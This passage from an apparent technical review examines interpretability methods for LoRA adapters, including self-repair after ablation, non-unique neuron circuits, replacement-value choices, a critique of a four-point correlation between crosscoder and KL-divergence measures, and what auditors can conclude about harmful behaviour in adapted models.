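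For adapters, a dormant path can also be a real mechanism. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one change in the weights. A rank-one adapter on a down-projection could therefore produce output from a pattern of coefficients that had no effect on the pretrained matrix's output. The path would accurately describe the adapted model, even though it would be an illusion in the base model. A successful rank-one edit also doesn't show that the matrix already stored the relevant fact.

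### Compensation by other components

Removing an important part of a model can have little effect because other parts take over. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind answers factual questions. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts. Attention layer 20 then contributed more to the answer than before, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lowered the leading token's score, lowered it less.

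Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models from several families compensate when a single attention head is removed. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right token, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the model has made up 0.3. The amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They attribute a substantial part of the effect, possibly 30%, to layer normalisation, because removing a head often shrinks the residual stream and normalisation then scales up everything that remains.

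If other layers compensate for the removed write directions, the removal test could underestimate how much an adapter relies on them. In the clamped run, feed-forward layers cannot compensate because their coefficients are fixed. But if those layers would normally cancel part of what the adapted attention layers write, clamping also prevents that and makes attention look more effective than it is. Repeating both tests with the normalisation factors held at their original values would show how much of the result comes from rescaling.

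### Several explanations for one network

Even perfect interventions may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each as a sequence of logic gates.

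The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as hidden-layer width increased from two to five. Training the network on several functions at once reduced the number. A language model learns a vast number of tasks, so the toy results may exaggerate the problem, though Méloux and colleagues note that this would have to be shown.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for the same problem in three pretrained models with one to two billion parameters. Yavuz asked two-step questions, such as which villain opposes the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their coefficients with those from a simpler question about the first step alone, here who the main character is. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba", to the correct one, "Scar".

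Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In one model, four neurons were enough to change the Lion King answer. For some questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preference. This happened in 3 of the 10 questions where the full group changed the preference in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident, but Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results.

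A successful transplant of a few amplified neurons therefore shows that amplifying them is enough to produce the behavior. The adapter may normally produce it another way, perhaps through a new direction, so the test also needs the clamped run, and a list of "the neurons responsible" should come with a search for other lists that work equally well.

### The choice of replacement value

The result of removing an activation depends on what replaces it. In a separate experiment on capital cities, Yavuz set 12 neurons in a small Qwen model to zero, which reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing each neuron's coefficient with its average, or with its value on other questions, changed almost nothing. The coefficients were nearly the same on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model depended on this constant signal, but the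 neurons carried no detectable information about the particular city. The usual control, zeroing random neurons, would not have revealed this problem because it had almost no effect.

Rushing and Nanda found that the replacement also affects layer normalisation. They studied one head in a small model, on the tokens where it mattered most. Normalisation enlarged the rest of the residual stream on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros. Zeroing a head that favoured the right token sometimes even raised that token's score.

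The clamped run avoids most of this difficulty because its replacement values come from the base model on the same text. The removal test is more vulnerable to it because, if a write direction has a large constant component in the base model, setting that component to zero could raise both models' losses even when the direction carries no information about the text. Using the average x̄ instead of zero avoids this error. Researchers could also insert values from other texts and check whether the result holds.

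### Twelve adapters compared by internal and output change

A simpler approach is to measure how much an adapter changes the model's activations and how much it changes the output. In *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, Blackwell describes 12 such experiments, which he ran with John Holman. They trained adapters for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on each of four kinds of text. All the adapters had rank 16, modified only the attention weights and were trained for 50 steps.

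They measured internal change with crosscoders trained on the activations of feed-forward layers. The score is the highest ratio of cross-reconstruction error to self-reconstruction error, roughly how much worse the crosscoder does when it has to rebuild one model's activations from the other's. They measured output change by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every next token the same probability. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model:

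| Training text | Internal change | Output change |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions and answers) | 39.8 | 1.41 |
| Marcus Aurelius, *Meditations* | 77.1 | 0.72 |
| Seneca, *Letters* | 99.5 | 1.24 |
| Advertising copy | 340.2 | 0.478 |

Blackwell reports a rank correlation of −0.80 between the two measures and concludes that they move in opposite directions at this scale. The correlation uses only these four points, as Blackwell's audio lesson *Fine Tuning Lora* confirms. Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, and 8 of those give a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, so chance would produce such a result a third of the time. Without the advertising copy, the correlation across the remaining three points is −0.5.

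The correlation across all 12 adapters is +0.71. Blackwell attributes this to larger models scoring higher on both measures. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make the four remaining points more informative. Those four points also can't support his claim of a "qualitative phase transition" between small and large models.

The individual cases are more useful than the correlation because two adapters are enough to show that rankings by this internal measure and by output can differ. The model trained on advertising copy changed most by the internal measure, yet it still agreed with the base model on the most likely next token 79% of the time. The model trained on Alpaca changed least internally but agreed only 41% of the time.

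Blackwell interprets the difference as building new features in one case and reweighting old ones in the other, which closely resembles the dispute between the new-direction and amplification accounts. The internal measure cannot establish this interpretation, because the feed-forward value vectors were frozen in every case and a high ratio can also come from a small self-reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues also showed that some crosscoders wrongly label shared features as new.

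The best causal evidence comes from the Alpaca model. Moving selected crosscoder features back towards their base values partly reversed the change in output, whereas moving the same number of random features, or adding noise of the same size, did not. This resembles the clamped run and supports the claim that the selected features affect the output. The same experiment on the advertising model would be more informative, because it could show whether that model's large internal change affects the output at all.

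### What an auditor may conclude

If clamping the coefficients removes a harmful behaviour, an auditor can conclude that, for the prompts tested, the behaviour depends on changed coefficients. The neurons that changed most are a sensible place to start looking for the cause, but other neurons may also be responsible, and a behaviour with an unknown trigger may depend on different ones.

A successful transplant shows that the base model's own value vectors and later layers can produce the behaviour once something sets the coefficients. It does not show that the base model already had the behaviour, because there may be no ordinary prompt that produces those coefficients. If fixed multiples also predict the changes on new kinds of text, the auditor can estimate side effects from the base model's activity. Otherwise, the adapted model needs testing in every area where people will use it.

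When removing the write directions harms the adapted model but not the base model, the auditor should supplement the base model's labels by collecting texts on which the adapter writes most strongly and examining how later layers respond. If removal eliminates a harmful behaviour in testing, this is evidence that the behaviour depended on those directions on the tested prompts. The edited model may still be unsafe, since other components may restore the behaviour on different prompts.

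A large internal change with little change in output is a reason to test more varied prompts, but it doesn't prove hidden behaviour. A small internal change isn't reassuring either, as the Alpaca adapter shows. For narrowly trained models, the bias described in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* can help an auditor work out what the training data was about and choose relevant prompts, but it doesn't show whether the adapter amplified an old direction or introduced a new one.

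Blackwell recommends measuring both internal and output change when deciding whether a company has "substantially modified" a model under the EU's AI Act. Using both is reasonable because either measure alone can miss changes. But four adapters are too few to set a threshold for either measure, and auditors should not present a high crosscoder score as the amount of new behaviour the model has learned.
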